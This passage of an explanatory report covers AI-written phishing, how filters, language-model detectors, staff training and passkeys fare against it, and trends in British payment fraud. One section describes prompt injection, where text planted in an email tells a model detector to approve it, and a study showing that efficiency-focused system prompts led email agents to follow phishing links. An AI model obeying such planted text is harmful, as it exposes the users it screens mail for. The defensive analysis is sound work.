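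In the benchmark, Rspamd scored exactly zero on phishing from GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude. A filter that gives every message the same verdict gets that score, so Rspamd probably let all of them through. In Virus Bulletin's live test in May 2026, the same free software caught 55% of phishing, which is still poor. Live mail arrives with a sender, servers and links that Rspamd can check, which may explain why it did better there, but the two tests used different messages, so the comparison is only suggestive. The commercial filters in the live test caught nearly everything.

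Commercial products also have this weakness when they can analyse little except the text. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Bisztray and Gruschka, 2025) cites a study in which Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint all became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing messages. This agrees with the Teesside result for Gmail.

A more careful attacker can also weaken the sender and link checks. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each agent received a differently worded message about a different property, sent from a different real mailbox. These first messages asked ordinary questions about prices and viewings. Once an agent replied, the attacker sent an invitation to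 a video meeting, with a link that passed through a genuine Google address before redirecting to another site.

Nearly every signal in that campaign looked clean. The senders had no bad history, no text was repeated, and the link's domain belonged to Google. The first message also asked for nothing, so a detector that looks for suspicious requests had nothing to flag until the conversation was under way. Estate agents have to answer strangers, so a filter can't simply treat every first contact as suspicious. Proofpoint concludes that filters should assess what a message is meant to get the reader to do. It sells a filter that works this way, but Chen and colleagues, who have no product to sell, also recommend that detectors model the intent behind a message and not its surface wording. Proofpoint has not published how often such campaigns get through, so the case shows only that the sender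 and link checks can fail together.

### Retraining on generated mail

An obvious remedy is to train detectors on model-written phishing. Eskandarian and colleagues, who include staff at Mastercard, had commercial models write new versions of real phishing emails, some with personal details, and mixed these with the originals. They trained a medium-sized language model on the mixture, then trained a much smaller one to imitate its judgements (distillation). The small model has 4.5 million parameters, few enough to run on a phone or a mail gateway without special hardware.

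On a mixed test of human-written and model-written mail, the small detector came within 1 to 2.5 points of much larger models on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of flagged messages that are phishing. So a company can cheaply build a detector that recognises the kinds of generated phishing it has already collected. Eskandarian and colleagues also argue for keeping traditional phishing in the training data, since detectors trained only on generated messages miss its traits.

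Generated phishing of an unfamiliar kind is much harder to detect. Eskandarian and colleagues describe a detector, built on Google's T5 language model, that identified 98.96% of model-written phishing in its developers' own study of a large organisation. When Chen and colleagues ran the same detector in their benchmark, it scored 0.41 on phishing from GPT-5.4 but below zero, slightly worse than guessing, on phishing from DeepSeek, Llama and Ministral. Its developers had built it for "lateral" phishing, which comes from a hijacked account inside the victim's own organisation, and its performance evidently didn't carry over to phishing in general.

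Another approach changes what the detector measures so that it can be trained without examples of generated phishing. Both Eskandarian and colleagues and Chen and colleagues discuss a system by Nahmias and others that asks several language models about the persuasion tactics in each email and feeds their answers to a simple classifier. The classifier was trained only on traditional phishing and legitimate email, yet it reached an F1 score of 91% on 333 generated spear-phishing emails (phishing tailored to one person).

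This appears to contradict the finding that persuasion no longer separates phishing from honest mail. Both could be true if people wrote the honest mail in the Nahmias test, because the persuasion in generated phishing would still stand out against it. A harder test would be to distinguish generated phishing from honest mail that a chatbot had also drafted. The method is also expensive, since running several very large models on every email costs far more than running one small detector.

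Some improvements that researchers describe as robustness to AI deal with an older spammers' trick, misspelling words to confuse filters. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, added a step that corrects spelling and splits words that the sender has run together. The step works well against misspellings, but a language model that rephrases a message leaves none to correct. An automatic attack that makes small spelling changes reversed one classifier's verdict on 431 of the 443 emails it had originally judged correctly. After the spelling correction, the classifier got 406 of the 431 right. Against a second attack, which can also replace whole words, the same correction let it get only 232 of 415 right.

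Kulal and colleagues report 94.26% accuracy and an F1 score of 84.39% on mail from a later period than their training data, but a filter that let everything through would have scored 83% accuracy on the same mix. All of the legitimate mail came from Enron employees around 2001, while the phishing dated from 2015 to 2024, so a detector could score well partly by recognising how people at Enron wrote. The test on model-written phishing used only 88 emails, 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama, so even a perfect result would be compatible with a miss rate of about 3%.

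### Language models as the detector

Language models may be able to detect phishing written by other models. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 detected phishing with more than 90% accuracy. Toth and colleagues cite several studies in which general-purpose models match or beat detectors trained specifically for the task. Heiding and colleagues similarly found that a Claude model flagged 97% of phishing emails.

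Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model takes instructions in the same form as the email it is judging. An attacker can therefore put text in the email that tells the model to approve it, which is known as prompt injection. Hasan and colleagues found that prompt injection could fool the models they tested, as could altered wording and the use of several languages.

Companies are also using language models as email agents that summarise mail, draft replies and sometimes follow links without asking anyone. The instructions a company writes for its agent then become part of the defence. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 emails, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote all the emails, half of them phishing with real malicious links and half legitimate. The agent had to decide whether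 to follow the links in each message or block them.

Six of the instruction sets ranged from very cautious to very permissive. Averaged over all 11 models, five of them did as follows:

| Emphasis of the instructions | Phishing let through | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Bare task, no emphasis | 43% | 23% |
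| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The average hides much larger differences. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, let through under 1% of phishing when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they described an assistant whose job was to avoid delays. A company that sells a productivity tool would naturally tell its agent to be efficient, so this can happen without anyone making a mistake.

Security-first instructions aren't a solution either, since models given them blocked more than half of all honest mail. Litvak then told the models to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the links. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked 3.8% of honest mail. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best result in the study, catching 96.7% of the phishing and blocking 5.0% of honest mail, with instructions that also warned it about deceptive content. At that 5% rate,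 a filter would have blocked about 59 of the 1,177 legitimate emails in Virus Bulletin's May test, in which the certified products blocked none.

Even those figures are probably too optimistic. In Litvak's collection, 98.4% of legitimate emails linked to the sender's own domain, which made the matching rule look very reliable. In practice, colleagues also send each other links to shared documents and video meetings on other companies' sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of that kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%.

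The rule was also easy to beat, because an attacker could satisfy it by registering a domain and using it for both the sender and the link. Litvak picked out 73 phishing emails that did this, and GPT-4o-mini's catch rate on them fell to 30.1%. Of the mistakes for which a model gave detailed reasons, 98% were consistent with the model having taken the match as a sign that the email was legitimate, as instructed. The narrow rule could also make good detectors worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's catch rate dropped from 94.6% to 75.4% when Litvak directed it to the domain check, apparently because it then neglected the other clues it had been using.

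Litvak left out the slower, more capable reasoning models as too expensive for sorting email, and stronger models have come out since, so the catch rates may be out of date. But even a better model can't tell from the message alone whether the sender's domain was registered yesterday. Litvak recommends giving the agent tools to look up a domain's age, check lists of known threats and open links in isolation. Mail providers already use much of this information, so the agent would work best behind an ordinary filter, with access to its data.

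### A kit that rewrites until the message gets through

In November 2026 researchers at the security company Varonis described a $6,000 phishing kit that tries out messages on spam filters and automatically rewrites any that they block (Udinmwen, 2026, *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*). The kit also strips out patterns typical of machine writing. A little over a year earlier, Varonis' *SpamGPT* (2025) had described another kit for sale on underground forums, which combined text generation with tools for running a whole email campaign.

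Attackers have always revised messages that filters blocked, and Hao and colleagues saw signs that spammers were already comparing versions. Attackers used to learn from a failed campaign and then write a new one by hand. Now they can correct the wording before the first real victim receives anything, in however long the software takes. Cloudflare, by comparison, took about three months to noticeably reduce the number of sales-approach emails it missed, even after it had begun using language models to find them.

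A good text filter still makes it expensive to rewrite a phishing email until one version gets through. Suppose a filter stops 99% of rewrites and each attempt is independent. The kit then needs 100 attempts on average to get one message through. At three cents per attempt, which is what Czybik and colleagues paid for a whole personalised email, the successful message costs $3, more than the $1.70 that Heiding and colleagues estimated a phishing email to be worth. If the filter stops only 90%, the cost falls to 30 cents. An attacker after a large fraudulent invoice would pay either price, but a bulk spammer would have to reuse the successful wording many times, which gives the provider repeated text to recognise.

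The kit can also test messages only against filters that its user can reach. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that success against one detector often doesn't transfer to another, since XGBoost and SecureNet gave different results for most of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote. Testing is even less useful for predicting how a provider will treat the sender once thousands of messages have gone out and recipients have begun to complain. Varonis has not published how often the kit's messages reach real inboxes, and it sells security products, so the kit is evidence of what criminals can buy but not of how well it works.

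Retraining a text detector on last month's phishing is unlikely to keep up with software that rewrites messages on demand. Providers can respond faster by using signals that attackers can't test against in advance, such as complaints in the first minutes of a campaign, and by removing messages after delivery.

The companies that run chatbots could step in earlier, because a phishing kit that uses their chatbots has to send them its requests. Of the 18 defences against generated phishing that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only three work at this stage, by screening what people ask a model to write. But a request to rephrase a business email looks innocent, and attackers can split a suspicious task into harmless-looking parts. They can also run a model on their own computers, where no company sees the requests. DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download, and SecureNet caught only 7.4%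 of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote.

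## Phishing that reaches the reader: clicks, training and sign-in

Once a phishing email gets past the filter, the harm depends on whether the reader clicks and what the attacker can take after the click. Many companies try to reduce clicks by training staff. They can also change how people sign in, so that a deceived employee has no password to give away.

### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

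A widely repeated claim is that 54% of people click on AI-written phishing, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Both numbers come from the experiment in which Heiding and colleagues estimated that automated phishing costs four cents an email. They recruited 101 people through flyers around campuses and messages to university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or charity donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

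| Group | Email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Real spam, reworded until email programs accepted it | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Human experts | An invitation to a research project, written to suit many fields | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Fully automated | A different email for each person, researched and written by AI | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| AI-assisted | The same tool, with a person checking and correcting its work | 14 of 25 (56%) |

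The tool searched the web for each volunteer, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile that a language model used to write the email. The profile was accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. In the AI-assisted group, people edited the text of about half the emails, mostly changing a word or two, and the edits made almost no difference to the click rate.

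The four cents cover only the fees for running the models. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool took 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. Under their middle assumption about how many clicks lead to money, an attacker on an average global wage would have to target nearly 10,000 people to recover that. A criminal who buys a ready-made kit, such as the $6,000 one Varonis described, avoids most of the development cost.

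The gap between the 12% and 54% click rates can't be credited to AI alone. The control email was lightly adapted spam, while the other groups received messages about their own studies or research, and the human experts also got 54% without AI. The experiment does suggest that a cheap tool can match experts who write by hand, but even that result is uncertain. With 26 people in a group, 14 clicks are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. A mistake also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13, so the experts' true rate could be well above or below the tool's.

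In an earlier test with 112 participants, which Heiding and colleagues described in May 2024, emails written by experts drew clicks from 74% of recipients, those by GPT-4 from 37%, and GPT-4 emails edited by experts from 62%. GPT-4 worked from short requests, such as one for an email offering Harvard students a Starbucks gift card, whereas the later tool researched each person first. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the personal research probably helped too.

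The volunteers were also unusually easy to target. They had signed up for emails that matched their interests and supplied details that helped the tool find the right person. Students and researchers expect invitations from strangers to join projects. The emails came from an unfamiliar domain, which worked against the attacker because the sender was the most common reason people gave for suspicion. A criminal using a colleague's hijacked account would not have that problem. Still, the much larger university trial by Czybik and colleagues is a better guide to ordinary recipients. AI-personalised emails drew clicks from 10% of recipients in that trial, compared with 54% in this experiment.

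Microsoft (2025) brought the 54% to a much wider audience in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, comparing it with 12% for "standard attempts". Microsoft gives no citation for that comparison, but two sentences later it cites the 2024 preprint by Heiding and colleagues for the claim that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. It also gives no sample or method for the click rates, although charts elsewhere in the report name the Microsoft team that supplied their data. Microsoft almost certainly took the figures from the volunteer experiment rather than measuring click rates itself.

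The figure then appeared with no link to the experiment. Microsoft printed it as a headline number in a summary, beside statistics from its own systems, and SC World's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* reported it as one of Microsoft's findings. Readers could reasonably assume that Microsoft, which screens five billion emails a day, had counted the clicks itself. The figure is based on 14 clicks among 26 volunteers, and the "standard" rate on three clicks on one reworded spam message.

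### The same models as detectors

In a separate test of models as detectors, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the phishing emails. All ten it missed were among 53 everyday phishing emails, mostly from public collections. It flagged every email that a model or a human expert had written for the study. This is odd, because the everyday emails should have been easy to catch.

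GPT-4o did far worse on the same emails. It flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to the volunteers, and it wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones. A company that relied on the 97% result but installed a different model could have missed most of the attacks. In a smaller trial, the models detected more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what it was for, although that question also led Mistral's model to flag many legitimate emails.

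Screening 1,000 emails this way cost between $3 and $9. That is less per email than the attacker pays, but the defender has to screen all mail, not only phishing. At those prices, checking all five billion of Microsoft's daily emails would cost at least $15 million a day. A provider would do better to screen most mail with cheap checks and use a large model only for doubtful messages.

### What training does to the click rate

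Employers commonly test their staff with simulated phishing emails. In a method called embedded training, anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of advice. A falling click rate is weak evidence that staff have improved, because the later emails may have been easier to spot.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month. The control group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four groups saw either a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email they had fallen for. The security company Proofpoint, which sells the training material, supplied it, but university and hospital researchers did the analysis.

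Training helped a little. Trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. In absolute terms the average click rate across the ten emails fell by 1.7 percentage points, from about 13.8% to 12.0%. The choice of email mattered far more:

| Simulated email | Control group clicked | Trained groups clicked |
|---|---|---|
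| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker who changed the subject from passwords to holidays would raise the click rate by almost 30 percentage points, many times the reduction from training. Attackers also rarely need everyone to click. If an attacker writes to 20 employees who each decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% at the control group's average rate and about 92% at the trained groups' rate. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once, compared with fewer than 10% in the first month.

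Employees formally completed only 24% of training sessions, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the format, ended immediately. Older laboratory studies may have found larger benefits because their volunteers had agreed to spend time on the lesson. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had seen one without finishing it. More careful employees may have been more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished the static page did no better than those who closed it, although carefulness should have helped them too. For static training, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click.

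The hospital's staff also took a compulsory annual security course, with videos and quizzes from the training company KnowBe4. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

Other trials also found little benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that those who received embedded training clicked more than those who received none. A smaller trial by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a modest improvement, but trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. A reminder about phishing may therefore help as much as the training itself. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12,511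 people at an American financial technology firm and also found that training did not work.

Training could also make some people overconfident. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Much of this gap arose because some people are always more likely to click. After allowing for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the advice page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that people who click and come to no harm learn to think clicking is harmless. But everyone who clicked saw an advice page, so the data can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. Pages that appealed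 to emotion or urged people to report suspicious mail largely removed the increase.

Reporting may be a better reason to run these programmes. The university's staff reported 5.6% of the simulated emails. At that rate, an attacker who sent the same message to 1,000 people would prompt about 56 reports. An early report lets the organisation delete the remaining copies, even if dozens of people click. This helps much less when each employee receives a different, personalised email, because one person's report may not identify the other emails.

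Lain's company trial and Hydari's campaigns predate ChatGPT, and the hospital trial compared types of training, not human-written and generated emails. Training is unlikely to work better against generated emails, because they contain fewer of the mistakes that people learn to look for. A suspicious sender address or an unexpected request is still a useful warning, but a busy employee has to notice it every time.

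### Sign-in that checks the address

With a passkey, users don't need to notice that a sign-in page is fake. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces the password for one account. A phone, a laptop or a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer) can hold it. The protection comes from how the browser and the device handle the website's address.

1. When the user creates a passkey at, say, bank.example, the device generates a private key, which it never shows to the website, and a public key, which the website stores. The device files the private key under the domain bank.example.
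2. When the user returns to sign in, the website sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The browser checks which site it is really connected to. It lets a page request only passkeys that belong to that page's own domain, and it adds the page's address to the data that the device will sign.
4. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The device signs the data with the private key for that domain.
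5. The website uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose a flawless email takes the user to bank-example.test, a perfect copy of the bank's real site, bank.example. If the user types in a password and a six-digit code from a text message, the attacker's software passes them to the real bank within seconds, and the bank accepts them because they are correct. With a passkey, the copy can pass on the bank's challenge, but the browser finds no passkey for bank-example.test. If the copy asks for the bank.example passkey, the browser refuses because the domains don't match. Even if a signature got through, it would contain the copy's address and the bank would reject it.

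A user who believes a phishing email still can't hand over the account through a passkey sign-in, because there is no secret to type. The browser compares the site's domain name exactly with the one the passkey was registered for, so a model that writes more persuasive emails doesn't make this check any more likely to fail.

Microsoft says that multifactor authentication in general, meaning any second proof in addition to a password, including a code from a text message, blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. Many of those attempts are crude guesses at common passwords, so the figure is weak evidence of protection against a live relay attack like the one above. Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication for every account.

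A passkey's protection against phishing depends on what other sign-in methods the website accepts. If the site still accepts the old password, attackers can claim on a fake page that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead. Counts of people who have created a passkey therefore overstate how many are safe from phishing. The share of accounts that can no longer be opened with a password or a texted code would be a more useful figure.

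Partial adoption of passkeys probably won't make attackers give up. By Heiding and colleagues' estimates, an automated email is worth about $1.70 to the attacker and has running costs of about five cents. If better sign-in stopped nine out of ten successful attacks, each email would still be worth about 17 cents. Accounts with passkeys would be much safer, but attackers would have good reason to keep emailing everyone.

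### What a passkey leaves open

Passkeys protect the moment of signing in on a website, and attackers have been moving to other moments.

Device code phishing exploits the short codes that televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard often display so that users can connect them to an account from a phone or computer. The attacker starts this process and sends the code to the victim, who enters it on the service's real website and signs in there. A passkey works normally because the address is genuine, and the attacker's device gets access to the account. Of the device code phishing Microsoft saw in its reporting year ending June 2025, 93% came in the second half.

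**Stolen sessions.** After a successful sign-in, the website gives the browser a token, a piece of data that keeps the user signed in. Malicious software on the computer can copy the token, and the website may treat anyone who presents the copy as the user until it expires. Criminals often install such software with a trick called ClickFix, in which a fake error message or job application persuades people to paste a command into their computer. ClickFix accounted for 47% of the initial break-ins that Microsoft's Defender Experts team reported to customers, ahead of ordinary phishing at 35%. Generated text can help criminals here, since the victim has to follow instructions.

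**Account recovery.** People lose their phones, so every service needs a way to let them back in. An attacker who convinces a help desk that they own an account can have its sign-in method replaced. Recovery is then only as secure as the help desk's identity checks, and Microsoft lists password and second-factor resets among the possible results of deepfake impersonation.

**Payments that the victim makes.** Business email compromise was only 2% of the threats Microsoft observed, but 21% of attacks ended in it, compared with 16% in ransomware. Many of these frauds begin with a hijacked mailbox, and passkeys make mailboxes harder to hijack. But a criminal can also send a false invoice from a similar-looking domain without breaking into anything. The employee who pays it signs in to the bank's real website with their own passkey, so the bank sees a genuine customer making a payment.

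## British payment fraud: stolen cards against persuaded victims

A bank has to decide within seconds whether to release a payment. British banks record a payment as unauthorised fraud if a thief made it with a stolen card number or login, and as authorised push payment (APP) fraud if a criminal deceived the real customer into making it.

UK Finance, the trade body for more than 300 banks and other financial firms, has comparable figures for both types of fraud from 2020 onwards. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) shows that unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703.4 million in 2025, while authorised push payment (APP) losses rose by 19% to £576.4 million.

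### How a bank scores a payment

Fraud software gives each payment a risk score, much as a spam filter does for each email. It checks whether the customer has used this phone or computer before, whether the connection comes from a usual location, whether the amount fits past spending, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. Some banks also analyse typing and navigation, because a thief in a stranger's account may paste in details that the owner would type from memory, or search for a menu that the owner opens every week.

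Banks also share data about the accounts that receive stolen money. Criminals rarely use accounts in their own names, and instead move the money through the accounts of money mules, people they have paid or tricked into helping. When a victim reports a scam, a shared platform lets the victim's bank immediately alert the receiving bank, which can try to freeze any money left.

A simple way to combine all this evidence is to start with the odds that any payment is fraudulent and multiply them by a ratio for each warning sign. The ratio is how much more common the sign is among fraudulent payments than among honest ones:

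odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

The formula treats the signs as independent, which they never quite are, and banks' real models are more complicated. It still shows why a deceived customer is so hard to spot. In this invented example, one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent before the bank considers any evidence:

| Warning sign | Thief with a stolen login | Deceived customer |
|---|---|---|
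| Unfamiliar device | ×40 | absent |
| Unusual typing and navigation | ×20 | absent |
| First payment to this recipient | ×5 | ×5 |
| Unusually large amount | ×4 | ×4 |
| Combined | ×16,000 | ×20 |
| Chance that the payment is fraudulent | about 62% | about 0.2% |

The bank can reasonably block the thief's payment. If it blocked every payment that scored as high as the deceived customer's, it would stop about 500 honest payments for each scam, angering people who were paying a builder or a car dealer for the first time. If another bank has reported the receiving account as a mule, and such reports are 500 times more common among fraudulent payments than honest ones, the chance of fraud rises from 0.2% to about 50%. Shared mule data is valuable because it doesn't depend on the victim behaving oddly.

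It depends on somebody having already reported the account. UK Finance says its members disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, but criminals keep recruiting more. BioCatch, which sells behaviour-analysis software to banks, saw reported mule activity rise by 16% that year. *Cifas analysis shows UK needs better detection for record identity fraud* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a further large rise in figures from Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation.

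Patient criminals can remove the remaining warning signs too. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments in 2025, usually starting with small ones. By the time the criminal asks for a large sum, the recipient is familiar and the amounts have risen gradually. In purchase scams, where victims pay for goods that never arrive, the average loss was £671, which could be the price of an ordinary second-hand laptop.

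Behaviour analysis is most likely to catch a scam while a criminal is coaching the victim by phone, because the customer may hesitate or keep switching between the banking app and something else. The Scams Signal scheme also gives banks real-time information from mobile networks. None of this helps much with someone who believes an investment is genuine, since that person pays calmly and may be annoyed when the bank asks questions.

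Bank staff can sometimes stop scams better than software can. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect a scam call the police. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and came back to the branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. Staff called the police, who arrested two people. The scheme prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025, but few victims pay in a branch any more. Of about 519,000 fraudulent APP payments that year, victims made 5,289 in branches and more than 410,000 through mobile banking.

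### Losses to thieves

The table gives the yearly totals. The share stopped, calculated from UK Finance's figures, is the value of unauthorised fraud that banks prevented divided by the sum of the value prevented and the value lost.

| Period | Unauthorised losses | Share stopped | APP losses | APP cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £783.8m | 67% | £420.7m | 154,614 |
| 2021 | £730.4m | 65% | £583.2m | 195,996 |
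| 2022 | £726.9m | 62% | £485.2m | 207,372 |
| 2023 | £708.7m | 64% | £459.7m | 232,427 |
| 2024 | £744.2m | 67% | £484.0m | 231,474 |
| 2025 | £703.4m | 70% | £576.4m | 248,070 |
| First half of 2026 | £343.5m | 70% | £316.0m | 138,345 |

*UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports UK Finance's half-year results for 2026. Banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in those six months and lost £343.5 million, so they stopped 70.2% of attempted fraud by value. In 2025 they stopped £1.68 billion, or 70%, up from 67% in 2024.

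The share of attempted fraud that was stopped fell until 2022 and has risen since, the opposite of what one would expect if generated content had broken the defences. Including cheques exaggerates the fall, because banks stopped £238.5 million of cheque fraud in 2020 and only £19.8 million in 2022. For cards alone, the share rose fairly steadily, from 62% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. The share stopped is still an imperfect measure, because crude attempts can inflate it, as they can Gmail's catch rate, and UK Finance doesn't publish how many legitimate payments its members blocked.

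Losses per pound spent are better evidence. Card losses fell from £620.6 million in 2019, before the pandemic and language models, to £594.9 million in 2025, while card spending grew a great deal. UK Finance's ratio of fraud to card turnover fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2019 to 6.0p in 2022 and 5.7p in 2025. By this measure, the defences against card thieves have more than kept pace.

Defences have not kept pace if measured by the number of people affected. Confirmed card fraud cases rose from 2.75 million in 2019 to 3.78 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £226 to £158. UK Finance attributes this to stronger checks on online purchases, in particular the one-time passcode that a bank texts to the customer. Criminals now have to trick people into revealing the code, and then either make a single purchase or register the card in a digital wallet on their own phone. Almost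 all these victims get a refund, but they still have to notice the theft, report it and wait for a new card.

That trend partly reversed in the first half of 2026. Unauthorised cases fell by 17% to 1.64 million, but losses fell by only 2%, so the average loss rose from about £177 to £209. It is too early to tell whether criminals have found a way to take larger sums or banks have become better at stopping small ones.

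Remote banking fraud, in which a thief gets into an account through a website, an app or the telephone, shows the clearest improvement. Losses fell from £199.5 million in 2021 to £104.4 million in 2025. Telephone banking accounted for £7.9 million of the 2025 total, the lowest figure on record, even though voice-cloning tools were widely available. UK Finance credits voice-recognition software but adds that fewer customers bank by telephone.

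Card identity theft is an exception. A criminal opens a card account in somebody else's name or takes over an existing one, and this is the kind of unauthorised fraud where a forged document or a convincing message ought to help most. Losses rose from £26.3 million in 2021 to £79.1 million in 2023, then fell to £54.0 million in 2025, about twice the 2021 level. But something other than a chatbot began the rise, because losses had already reached £51.7 million in 2022 and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year.

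### Losses to persuasion

Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud reached £583.2 million in 2021, during the pandemic, then fell for two years before rising again in 2024. The 2025 total was just short of the 2021 peak. If the second half of 2026 is like the first, the year's losses will be about £630 million, a record. Inflation and the growth of mobile banking account for part of the rise in pounds lost. UK Finance doesn't publish a figure for APP fraud prevented, so nobody outside the banks can calculate the share stopped. Its annual report also doesn't give the ratio of APP losses to the value of bank transfers.

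UK Finance revises its data, which affects the half-year comparison. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* gives the figures for the first half of 2025 as first published, £372 million unauthorised and £257.5 million APP. The percentage changes in Business Quarter's article imply that UK Finance has since revised them to about £350 million and £259 million. Unauthorised losses fell by 2% in the first half of 2026 and total losses rose by 8% against the revised figures, compared with a fall of 8% and a rise of 5% against the original ones.

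APP losses rose by 22% on the revised figures, but most of that rise had happened by the end of 2025. Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year leaves about £317 million for the second half, almost the same as the £316 million lost in the first half of 2026. Cases rose from about 111,000 in the first half of 2025 to 137,000 in the second, and then to 138,000 in the first half of 2026. Christmas shopping can't be the whole explanation, or losses would have fallen back in the spring.

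### Which scams grew

UK Finance divides authorised push payment (APP) fraud into eight types in two groups. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay somebody genuine, such as a solicitor, but a criminal supplies different account details. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the person or company they intended to, but the goods, investment or relationship is fake.

| Type of scam | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
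|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice and mandate | £68.8m | £56.7m | £49.5m | £41.3m |
| CEO | £4.8m | £12.7m | £13.4m | £5.6m |
| Impersonating police or bank staff | £90.9m | £137.3m | £109.8m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £67.8m | £36.9m |
| **All malicious redirection** | £220.3m | £284.2m | £240.5m | £139.3m |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £67.0m | £118.1m |
| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £114.1m | £221.5m |
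| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £31.3m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £32.2m | £58.4m |
| **All malicious payee** | £200.5m | £298.8m | £244.6m | £437.2m |

Losses to redirection fell by 42% between 2022 and 2025, while losses to malicious payees rose by 79%. UK Finance's foreword lists CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a company's boss and demands an urgent payment, among the record lows. The number of cases, 197 in 2025, was a record low, but the sum lost was slightly higher than in 2020.

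Confirmation of Payee guards against redirected payments by having the customer's bank ask the receiving bank whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account. A criminal who perfectly copies a solicitor's email and inserts new account details still has to explain why the solicitor's name doesn't match the account. Banks have also told customers for years, in advertisements and on the payment screen, that a real bank never asks anyone to move money to a "safe account". UK Finance thinks these messages probably explain the fall in bank and police impersonation.

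Neither measure does much against a malicious payee. If a fraudster persuades a victim to pay "Harbour Growth Investments" (an invented example) and the account belongs to a company of that name, the check returns a match, which may even reassure the victim.

The split continued in the first half of 2026. Victims lost £126.3 million to investment scams, £66 million to purchase scams and £34 million to advance fee scams, in which they pay a fee or deposit to release something larger that never arrives. Advance fee cases more than doubled, and UK Finance's annual report had linked the 2025 increase to deposits for cars and holiday rentals that don't exist. Losses to the other five types together were about £90 million, almost exactly half their total for the whole of 2025, so as a group they have stopped falling.

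### Does AI explain the rise?

City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* quotes Ruth Ray, who heads UK Finance's economic crime work, as saying that AI "lowers the barrier to entry for criminals". The consumer group Which? also blames AI for making scams more sophisticated. Neither can support these claims with the loss figures, because banks don't record whether a criminal used AI.

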